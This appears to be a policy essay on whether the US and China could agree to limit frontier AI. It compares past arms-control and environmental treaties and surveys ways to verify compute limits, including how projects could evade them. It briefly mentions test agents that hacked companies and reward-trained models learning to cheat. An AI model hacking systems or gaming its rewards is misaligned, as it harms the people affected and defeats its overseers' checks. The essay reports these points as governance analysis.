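Some doubts can make a race safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that two states have more reason to pause when they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence, because neither can be confident of winning. The paper also identifies a case that the simple game leaves out, in which the leader is frightened enough to pause but the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. A worried leader could therefore fail to secure restraint even if it was willing to pause first.

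Doubt about a rival's progress can also help. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models teams competing to build the first AI. A team's score depends on its skill and rises if it neglects safety. The team with the highest score wins, and the more it has neglected safety, the likelier a disaster. If there are two teams, each regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, and skill can add up to twice as much to a score as neglecting safety can, the model gives no risk of disaster when the teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. The risk is 33 per cent if each knows only its own skill and 42 per cent if both know everything, because a team that sees a close rival neglects safety to stay ahead. With five teams, the risk is 60 per cent even when they know nothing about anyone's skill.

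*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this model, so the highest score no longer guarantees victory. When luck matters a good deal, the race is usually safer if states know each other's strength than if each knows only its own, because states that discover a wide gap have less reason to compete. Sharing this information makes the race more dangerous when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

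The paper illustrates this with Cold War races. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built them rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy had made that race worse, but openness intensified the space race. Sputnik, also in 1957, showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, which led President Eisenhower to speed up a satellite programme he had neglected. These examples fit the theory, but a few selected cases cannot confirm it.

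If American and Chinese laboratories are only months apart and even a small lead seems decisive, publishing every advance could make both sides hurry. But Fudenberg and Koh find that an agreed slowdown is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities for a time, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A treaty would therefore need a way to detect violations quickly, but it need not make every detail of each side's progress public.

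## Whether past treaties needed a disaster first

Game theory gives reasons why governments might or might not hold back before a catastrophe. The history of treaties is a more direct test of the Chatham House view that only a crisis will bring binding limits. Arms control agreements are rare in any circumstances. *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, counts about 225 since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. Some followed a disaster, but others did not, and the worst nuclear disaster in history produced no agreement.

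### After the Cuban missile crisis

People who think governments need a scare before they will agree to a treaty often cite the nuclear agreements of the 1960s. In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a partial test ban, which outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis was a near miss, much like the warning shots that some people hope for in AI.

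The three governments had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, largely because fallout from their tests alarmed the public. They could not agree on how many inspections each would allow to check for secret underground tests. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by still allowing underground tests, so all three could go on improving their weapons. The crisis probably hastened the deal, but the treaty was also easier to agree on because it needed no inspectors and required the signatories to give up little.

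The crisis explains even less of the NPT. Ireland began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in December 1961, ten months before the crisis. The superpowers were worried by a forecast of how far nuclear weapons would spread. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy was relying on a secret study by his defence secretary. The study predicted eight new nuclear states within ten years, and many more soon afterwards as bombs became cheaper. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and serious negotiations began in Geneva the next year.

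Though rivals, the American and Soviet governments both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, including their own allies. The main obstacle to a treaty was an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which Moscow saw as a way for West Germany to get control of nuclear weapons. After Washington dropped the plan, the two governments presented identical drafts in August 1967. Countries without the bomb then won concessions, including a promise of disarmament talks and an initial limit of 25 years on the treaty. It opened for signature in July 1968.

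Governments negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) mainly to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to many more countries, which had not yet happened. This counts against the view that treaties need a disaster first. But the diplomats in Geneva knew from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what a nuclear bomb could do to a city, so unlike AI negotiators, they did not have to persuade one another that the danger was real.

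The NPT was weak at first. France and China stayed out, as did several countries with weapons programmes, and Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Later shocks made it stronger. Exporters tightened their controls after India's test in 1974, and the treaty had grown from 46 member countries to 91 by 1975. In the 1990s inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA wrote stricter inspection rules, which 140 states have accepted. Robichaud advises against despair if the first AI rules look too weak.

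### Chernobyl

Chernobyl is the clearest example of a disaster that led quickly to an agreement. The reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September the members of the IAEA adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radioactive material across borders, and the other sets out how countries request and provide emergency help.

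Five months is very fast for a treaty. The drafters had guidelines to build on, which the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and this supports the Chatham House advice to have texts ready. But the conventions required very little. No country had to close a reactor, meet a safety standard or admit an inspector. A convention on the safety of nuclear power stations followed only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports.

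A serious AI accident might similarly lead to a duty to report accidents but not limit what laboratories build. Trump and Xi have agreed to create a warning channel without waiting for an accident.

### Agreements that no disaster preceded

In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases and weapons tests on the continent and lets the main parties inspect one another's stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit and on the Moon. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army regularly used them.

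The signatories gave up very little. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviewed attempts to restrict weapons since ancient times and found that bans on taking war to new places succeeded only when the rule was clear and weapons there had little military value. The Outer Space Treaty did not restrict long-range missiles that pass through space on the way to their targets. The ban on using lasers to blind enemy soldiers permanently still allows armies to dazzle them temporarily.

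Compliance was also easy to check at first. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) found that American officials expected their own intelligence services to spot Soviet bombs in orbit, because early military and civilian spacecraft looked and behaved differently. That changed in the 1970s, when a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The two countries tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Both recognised that an arms race in space could make war more likely, but neither could verify a ban without inspections that would reveal military secrets.

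These treaties show that rivals have sometimes agreed before a disaster, but they are much weaker evidence that rivals would limit something as valuable as frontier AI.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 was far more vivid proof of a new danger than any AI incident has been. Within a year the United States had proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, but the negotiations had failed by the end of 1946.

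Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied why. International control would normally have seemed naive, but the war and the shock of the bombings helped make it official American policy. Many of the scientists who had built the bomb campaigned for it, and even some hard-headed officials supported it for a time.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier acceptable to Congress, to present the proposal. Baruch based it on the Acheson–Lilienthal Report but made the terms harsher. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Since the United States would give up little in the early stages, it could learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw.

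A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the reverse. The United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

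Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not seem to fear its effects. He opposed letting in foreign inspectors, who might have found targets for an American attack. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer policymaking would have saved the plan. They think success would have required radically different circumstances, such as equal military strength on both sides. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

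Hiroshima was a disaster for Japan, but the United States also saw it as a military success, and it gave the Soviet Union a reason to catch up. The two governments that most needed to agree had not suffered the harm themselves. This fits the Chatham House condition that all major powers must share the damage. It also supports the fear that countries will want more AI if they see it win battles.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that researchers tend to draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan. But it is a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one large shock could have changed its outcome. In their view, today's great powers know more about each other than the wartime allies did, and their interests conflict less. However, private companies lead AI development, and people find it harder to picture an AI accident than an exploding bomb.

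### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, is the best precedent for acting on incomplete science. It limits chemicals that destroy ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and non-toxic compounds that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland concluded that CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Two other scientists had already suggested that chlorine could keep destroying ozone there for decades.

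Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without proof of the danger. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Computer models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels, and their forecasts changed with every revision. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease.

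The one alarming sign came in 1985, when British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica in early spring was about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Most scientists considered this "ozone hole" an anomaly that might have natural causes, since no model had predicted it. It had not shown up in American and Japanese satellite data because computers automatically rejected readings so far below the expected range.

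Billions of dollars in investments and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on CFCs and related chemicals. The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls, arguing that substitutes did not exist or would cost too much. Benedick recalls coming across an official European negotiating instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French producer.

DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had less to lose from restrictions than its sales suggested. The American company held about a quarter of the market, but it had identified a substitute in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth. Restricting every producer's CFCs could create a market for that substitute. Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont and its British competitor ICI strongly influenced their governments' negotiating positions.

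American companies also expected rules at home. Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* describes a 1977 law that made action on ozone the default even while the science was uncertain. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans the following year. *Du Pont*, a critical account of the company, quotes Du Pont's testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Unlike domestic rules, a treaty would also bind the company's foreign competitors.

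The first version of the protocol covered eight chemicals and required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century. Proof of the damage came six months later, in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere had fallen between 1969 and 1986, and that CFCs and related chemicals were responsible for the Antarctic hole. According to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the ozone issue, DuPont announced that same month that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available, three weeks after it had refused to do so.

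Governments agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they set an earlier deadline of 1996 for industrial countries. The list of controlled chemicals grew to more than 90. The negotiators had prepared for such changes by creating expert panels to review the evidence regularly. A fund helped poorer countries pay for the switch. The ozone layer is slowly recovering.

Benedick calls the Montreal Protocol preventive action rather than a response to harm. He helped negotiate it, so he has reason to praise it, and the ozone hole may have frightened governments more than his account suggests. But governments imposed real costs on powerful companies even though no disaster had injured large numbers of people. The protocol is therefore strong evidence against the claim that only a disaster can produce binding limits.

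The history of ozone depletion also supports the case for an early AI treaty, because it shows that people can cross a dangerous threshold without gradual warning. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen to about three times its natural level with no visible effect on ozone before the hole opened. The damage to ozone was at least slow enough to repair, but a loss of control over AI might not be.

CFCs were easier to give up than frontier AI would be, because refrigerators can work with a different gas, while a government that renounced the most capable AI would have no equivalent source of military and economic power. A country that secretly kept making CFCs would also have gained no military advantage. The Montreal Protocol is a better guide to how an AI treaty could develop than to whether the United States and China would sign one. They could begin with modest limits and let expert panels recommend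 tighter ones, somewhat as Scholefield and colleagues propose for AI safety institutes.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

A treaty that comes before a disaster can also fail badly. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. No biological attack had prompted it. The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies.

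The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet government exploited this weakness. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a programme that employed more than 50,000 people. They produced and stockpiled anthrax, smallpox and other agents, and prepared some of them for intercontinental missiles. The programme stayed secret until Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, another defector, told American officials more in 1992.

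Even this discovery did not lead to an inspection system for the treaty. Government experts began studying possible inspection methods in 1991, but the United States rejected the resulting proposal in 2001. American officials argued that a country could still cheat by hiding work in laboratories it did not have to declare, and they worried that inspections would expose companies' trade secrets. In 2024 the convention had 187 parties and a support unit of three full-time staff. Shocks had strengthened the NPT and the Montreal Protocol, but both already had a working system of inspection or expert review to build on.

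Inspections do not guarantee compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of another member, which may not refuse. Syria joined in 2013 and still used chemical weapons, while Russia protected it in the Security Council. But inspectors could at least gather evidence of what Syria had done.

The Soviet case is worrying for AI because biological research and AI development both take place in ordinary buildings, often for peaceful purposes, and a small quantity of the product can be enough to make more. A government that obeyed an unverified AI treaty could fall behind a cheating rival without knowing it.

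### What best predicts success

The main cases compare as follows:

| Agreement or attempt | Disaster beforehand | Value given up | Agreement among rivals | Verification | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Very high: the most powerful weapon known | Shared aim in public, deep mistrust | International ownership and inspection | No treaty |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None | Low | Yes | Inspection of stations | Lasting restraint |
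| Partial test ban, 1963 | Near miss over Cuba | Low: underground tests continued | Yes | Each country's own monitoring | Less fallout, but the arms race went on |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None | Low | Yes | Mainly each country's own intelligence | Lasting, but no later ban on anti-satellite weapons |
| NPT, 1968 | Near miss over Cuba | Low for the nuclear powers, varied for others | Yes, on stopping the spread | IAEA inspections, stricter after the 1990s | Nine nuclear-armed states today |
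| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | Moderate: nuclear powers had an alternative | On paper | None | Huge secret Soviet violation |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | Almost none | Yes | None | Fast agreement, no limits on reactors |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | None, but an unexplained ozone hole | High commercial value, with substitutes coming | Reached after hard bargaining | National reports and expert reviews | CFCs almost eliminated |
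| Ban on blinding lasers, 1995 | None | Low: dazzling lasers remain legal | Yes | None | Successful so far |
| Limits on frontier AI, December 2026 | None, but test agents have hacked companies | Very high, with no substitute | Partial | Unproven | No treaty |

A prior disaster is a poor predictor of success. Governments reached most of these agreements without one, and the worst disaster in the table was followed by a failure. The value of what states had to give up is a better predictor. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to restrict it, but it is not the only one. Armies have mostly refrained from using poison gas, even though it would be useful, because they fear the enemy would respond in kind. Germany used gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate.

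States also need to be able to check on one another. After the First World War, the great powers tried to limit warships, armies and aircraft. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), they succeeded only with large warships. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could easily count new ones. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them because they might discover how weak its defences were. All these talks followed the same war, so its horror cannot explain why only the naval ones succeeded.

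Missile talks after the Cuban crisis followed a similar course. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, less than two years after the crisis, when the memory of it should have helped most. The superpowers agreed on limits in 1972, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better spy satellites. In a later article, Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on changes in the rockets, since military missiles had moved into underground silos and no longer looked like space launchers. On either explanation, the superpowers agreed because compliance had become easier to check.

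Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 military technologies. The prospects for agreement were best when a technology had few uses and observers could easily tell military from civilian versions. They were worst when it had many uses and the versions looked alike, as with drones and cyber weapons. The only agreement in that group was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system.

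Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval can also make rivals more likely to reach a deal, by making them less sure of each other's intentions. A government that was certain its enemy would cheat may then decide that an agreement is worth trying, provided it includes strict monitoring. Her example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which the superpowers signed when Mikhail Gorbachev was new in power and Ronald Reagan was in political trouble. A change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could therefore improve the chances of an AI treaty without any accident.

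### How the choice of cases misleads

Either side can easily find examples that favour it. Treaties that exist are better known than attempts that failed, so a list of treaties makes agreement without a disaster look easier than it is. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* recounts how delegates at the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 tried and failed to limit navies during a worsening arms race. The great powers agreed on naval limits only in 1922, after the First World War. That is one of the better arguments that treaties need a disaster first, although the war had also removed the German fleet and left governments short of money.

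The word "disaster" is flexible too, and almost every treaty has something frightening in its past. A supporter of the crisis thesis can count the ozone hole as a crisis, or trace the ban on biological weapons back to the gas attacks of the First World War, while a critic can dismiss the Cuban missile crisis because nobody used a nuclear weapon. A fairer test would include all 225 agreements in Vaynman's catalogue and the failed attempts to reach one, and would define in advance how severe and how recent an event must be to count.

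The record is also limited to disasters that people survived and could respond to. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to add it to the table. Past treaties can therefore show how governments usually behave, but they cannot show that waiting for a disaster is safe.

### Where AI fits

Limits on the leading powers' own frontier AI most resemble the Baruch Plan. Each side would have to give up a possible source of dominance, and each would suspect the other of hiding work. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) stress in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that states are investing heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power. Péczeli (2024) thinks arms control can help manage competition in emerging technologies but not limit their development.

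AI seems to belong with the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe found hardest to control, because it has many uses and its purpose is hard to tell from a model's file or a data centre's exterior. Their study leaves out technologies that merely enable weapons, such as electricity, partly because states have little to gain by limiting them. That reasoning may not apply to frontier AI, since a government that seriously feared loss of control would have much to gain from mutual limits.

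Early rules also tend to rest on wrong guesses about a technology. Delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned projectiles filled with poison gas but did not mention canisters, which Germany used in its early gas attacks in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that bans on new weapons work better when they target a weapon's intended effect, as the ban on blinding lasers does, than when they target technical details that may change. A limit on training computation depends on such a detail. But a rule based on intended effects would not prevent loss of control, which no developer intends. An AI treaty would probably need a technical limit and, like the Montreal Protocol, a quick way to revise it.

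Some advocates of an AI treaty reply that negotiators do not need the right rules at the start. They point out that governments negotiating nuclear treaties disagreed about tests, missiles and inspections, but all wanted to avoid a nuclear war and could judge each proposal by whether it made one less likely. On this view, governments should first agree that nobody may build a superintelligence until it is safe, then work out the details in negotiations.

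A shared aim seems to help but is not enough. The lack of one weakened the Pandemic Agreement. In 1946, American and Soviet diplomats both said they wanted to prevent atomic war, yet each side proposed a plan that would have left the other exposed. The leading governments do not yet fully share even an aim for AI, since Xi wants AI kept under human control but Kratsios doubts the danger.

Washington and Beijing come closest to agreement on keeping powerful models away from terrorists. The NPT had a similar aim. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while continuing to develop their own. The precedents suggest that such an agreement could be reached without a disaster, but they give much less reason to expect a treaty that would stop work at the leading powers' own laboratories.

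## Whether compliance with an AI treaty could be checked

An AI treaty would depend on verification, as earlier arms treaties did. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles after each became able to count the other's. But the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for sixteen years under a treaty that had no inspectors. For AI, the obstacle is political will if good verification methods exist and governments decline to use them. But if no method works, even two governments that badly wanted a treaty would have reason not to sign one.

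### What a verifiable pause would need

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. The length of the tasks that leading models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Anthropic wrote that full self-improvement had not arrived and might never do so, but could come before most institutions were ready.

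Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing AI development, and it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In its view, a meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes.

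Anthropic thinks AI will be harder to control than missiles because training runs are far easier to conceal than silos. The inputs to training also have many ordinary uses, so a large order for chips is weak evidence of the buyer's plans. The paper's example of successful verification is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. But Anthropic points out that such systems, and the trust behind them, took decades to build, and it doubts there will be that much time with AI.

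AI development is harder to monitor than missile silos, but at present the largest projects are still physically conspicuous. A frontier training run takes thousands of chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a town. Monitoring will become harder if developers learn to do the same work with far fewer chips.

Scientific American found Anthropic "short on specifics". Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public only days before its call for a pause. A promise to pause once verification exists requires nothing of a company until somebody builds the verification. Other researchers have done more of the detailed work on how to build it than Anthropic has.

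### Counting chips and watching data centres

A register could record each advanced AI chip when it leaves one of the few factories that make them, and then record who owns it. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the chips there with the register. Sales records and export licences already hold some of this information, but no international register exists.

Chips already in use would be hard to trace, but their share of the world's AI computing power would shrink quickly. According to Goldstein, that total has grown by more than 300 per cent a year since 2022. At that rate, today's chips would provide at most a quarter of it after one year and a sixteenth after two.

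*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of chip tracking, inspections and export controls, considers only whether each method could work technically and sets aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes that would arise. It does not cover consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors, so it leaves open whether people could use them to break a treaty's limits.

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Satellites can photograph their buildings and cooling equipment, and Scher and colleagues note that power use, heat and network traffic give outsiders some clues to what happens inside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of a site's fences and gates as highly feasible in under two years. Data centres already have fences and cameras, and the START nuclear treaty provides a model. Inspectors could put their own cameras inside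 to check that nobody adds, removes or alters chips. The IAEA increasingly uses round-the-clock surveillance in the same way.

Power readings are harder to interpret. Older chips use more electricity for the same work, so if a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds, the same power draw could correspond to very different amounts of AI training.

### Checking what the chips do

A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train the next model. Inspectors who had counted every chip would still need to know whether the chips were being used for training.

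*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that cloud companies' billing records and other usage data already cover the main signs a regulator would look for. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work quite accurately when the customer cooperates. But nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are trying to evade detection, and it becomes less accurate when they spread training over several providers. Identity checks have a similar weakness, because a customer refused by one provider can go to another. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for such checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

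Another approach is to limit what the hardware can do. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors could restrict the connections between chips so that a data centre could run existing models but not train new ones.

Monitoring devices inside AI chips are still at the research stage. Engineers have proposed sealed areas of a processor that certify what it has run, small components that monitor the traffic to a chip's memory, and enclosures that show whether anyone has tampered with them. The United States and China would each have to trust that the other had not rigged the devices. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by proposing digital fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a group of chips. These would give inspectors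 raw evidence of how an operator used the chips, but inspectors would need other methods to establish whether that use was allowed.

Companies' own records could show how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, along with the person responsible and the code and data involved. The company would separate the jobs that make its models more capable from all the others and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their illustration, pacing reduces the share of a company's computing spent on capabilities from 66 per cent to 20 per cent.

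Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to evade it. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. That is accurate enough to tell 66 per cent from 20 per cent, but a secret project smaller than the error could go undetected.

Parts of this have begun voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its computing and how much of its AI research is done by AI. The company also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with about the same access as its own risk staff. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Amodei wants legislation to require such evaluators,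 as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but for now either company could withdraw.

### Model weights and research

No method can prove that a copy of a model's weights does not exist. Inspectors could watch the network traffic leaving a data centre, which would make it harder to move the weights out unnoticed. Once a copy has left, chip monitoring would reveal its use only if someone ran it on a large scale.

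Research is also hard to observe, since a new training method can begin as an idea in one person's head. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher, the draft treaty's lead author, lists 28 possible verification methods, including whistleblower protection, search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. He warns that some are not ready to use and that others might prove undesirable. How easily inspectors could verify a ban depends partly on how much computing the forbidden experiments need, because large experiments leave more traces.

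Whistleblowers can reveal what instruments miss, but governments cannot count on one coming forward in time, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

| What inspectors would check | Methods in use or nearly ready | Methods still in research | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, export licences, counts on site | Tamper-proof enclosures | Chips already in use |
| Data centres | Satellite pictures, cameras, monitored gates, power readings | Reliable power checks at mixed sites | Small sites |
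| Training runs | Billing records, customer checks, company audits | On-chip monitors, software that resists deception | Work spread over many places |
| Model weights | Ordinary computer security | Joint monitoring of network traffic | Copies that have already left |
| Research | Whistleblowers, warrants, intelligence | Routine reviews of training code | Work that needs few chips |

### Why compute thresholds age

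Most of these methods would enforce a limit on computing, such as the ceilings in the draft treaties. Even perfect enforcement would achieve little if developers could build dangerous models below the limit.

This problem has become more immediate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that California and New York use in their laws to define a frontier model. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that these include some of the models that advanced the frontier. Anthropic's very largest models may have taken more.

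Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years.

About 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²⁶ operations in four months. To get the same result in the same time, a developer would need about 1,700 chips a year from now, 280 in two years and 46 in three. Inspectors would find it hard to locate so few chips.

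Other estimates of the rate differ widely. An earlier paper by Ho and others found a threefold annual gain between 2012 and 2023, counting only the first stage of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a 16- to 60-fold annual gain for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached. The table shows how each rate would affect a training run that takes 10²⁶ operations today. The last column uses the ceiling on new models in Scher and colleagues' draft.

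| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Time until the run fits under 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

The arithmetic probably exaggerates the danger from very small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient but a run of 10²⁰ only 10% more efficient. A treaty that restricted research would also slow these efficiency gains, if inspectors could enforce the restriction.

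Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction brings more developers under the rules. Anthropic has asked since June for American rules to start at 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's objection that an Anthropic-written bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets only about fifteen months of progress.

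Kaplan's disclosure quickly worried supporters of a treaty. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post's example was Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to share their research openly because inspectors would monitor every group of chips large enough to use it dangerously. One reader replied that the effect depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Another concluded that secret projects would be easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause could not last as long.

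Growth in the number of chips has a similar effect. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that computing power keeps growing during a pause even if everyone complies, so a country that starts cheating later will need less time to match the most capable AI that existed when the pause began. Suppose a hidden project uses a fixed share of a country's chips and would need a year to do this if it began at the start of the pause. If the country's computing power doubles annually, the same project would need only three months if it began two years later. Inspectors would have to get faster at finding violations just to keep the treaty as safe as it was at the start.

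Counting all of a developer's chips should remain useful for longer than limiting single training runs. Kaplan thinks a company might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run, but he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers use huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data, which a limit on single training runs would not restrict.

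### Measuring the models instead

A treaty could rely on direct measurements of models' abilities. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

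Kaplan objects that this score misses what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when they practise tasks for rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of abilities and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. It might also push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

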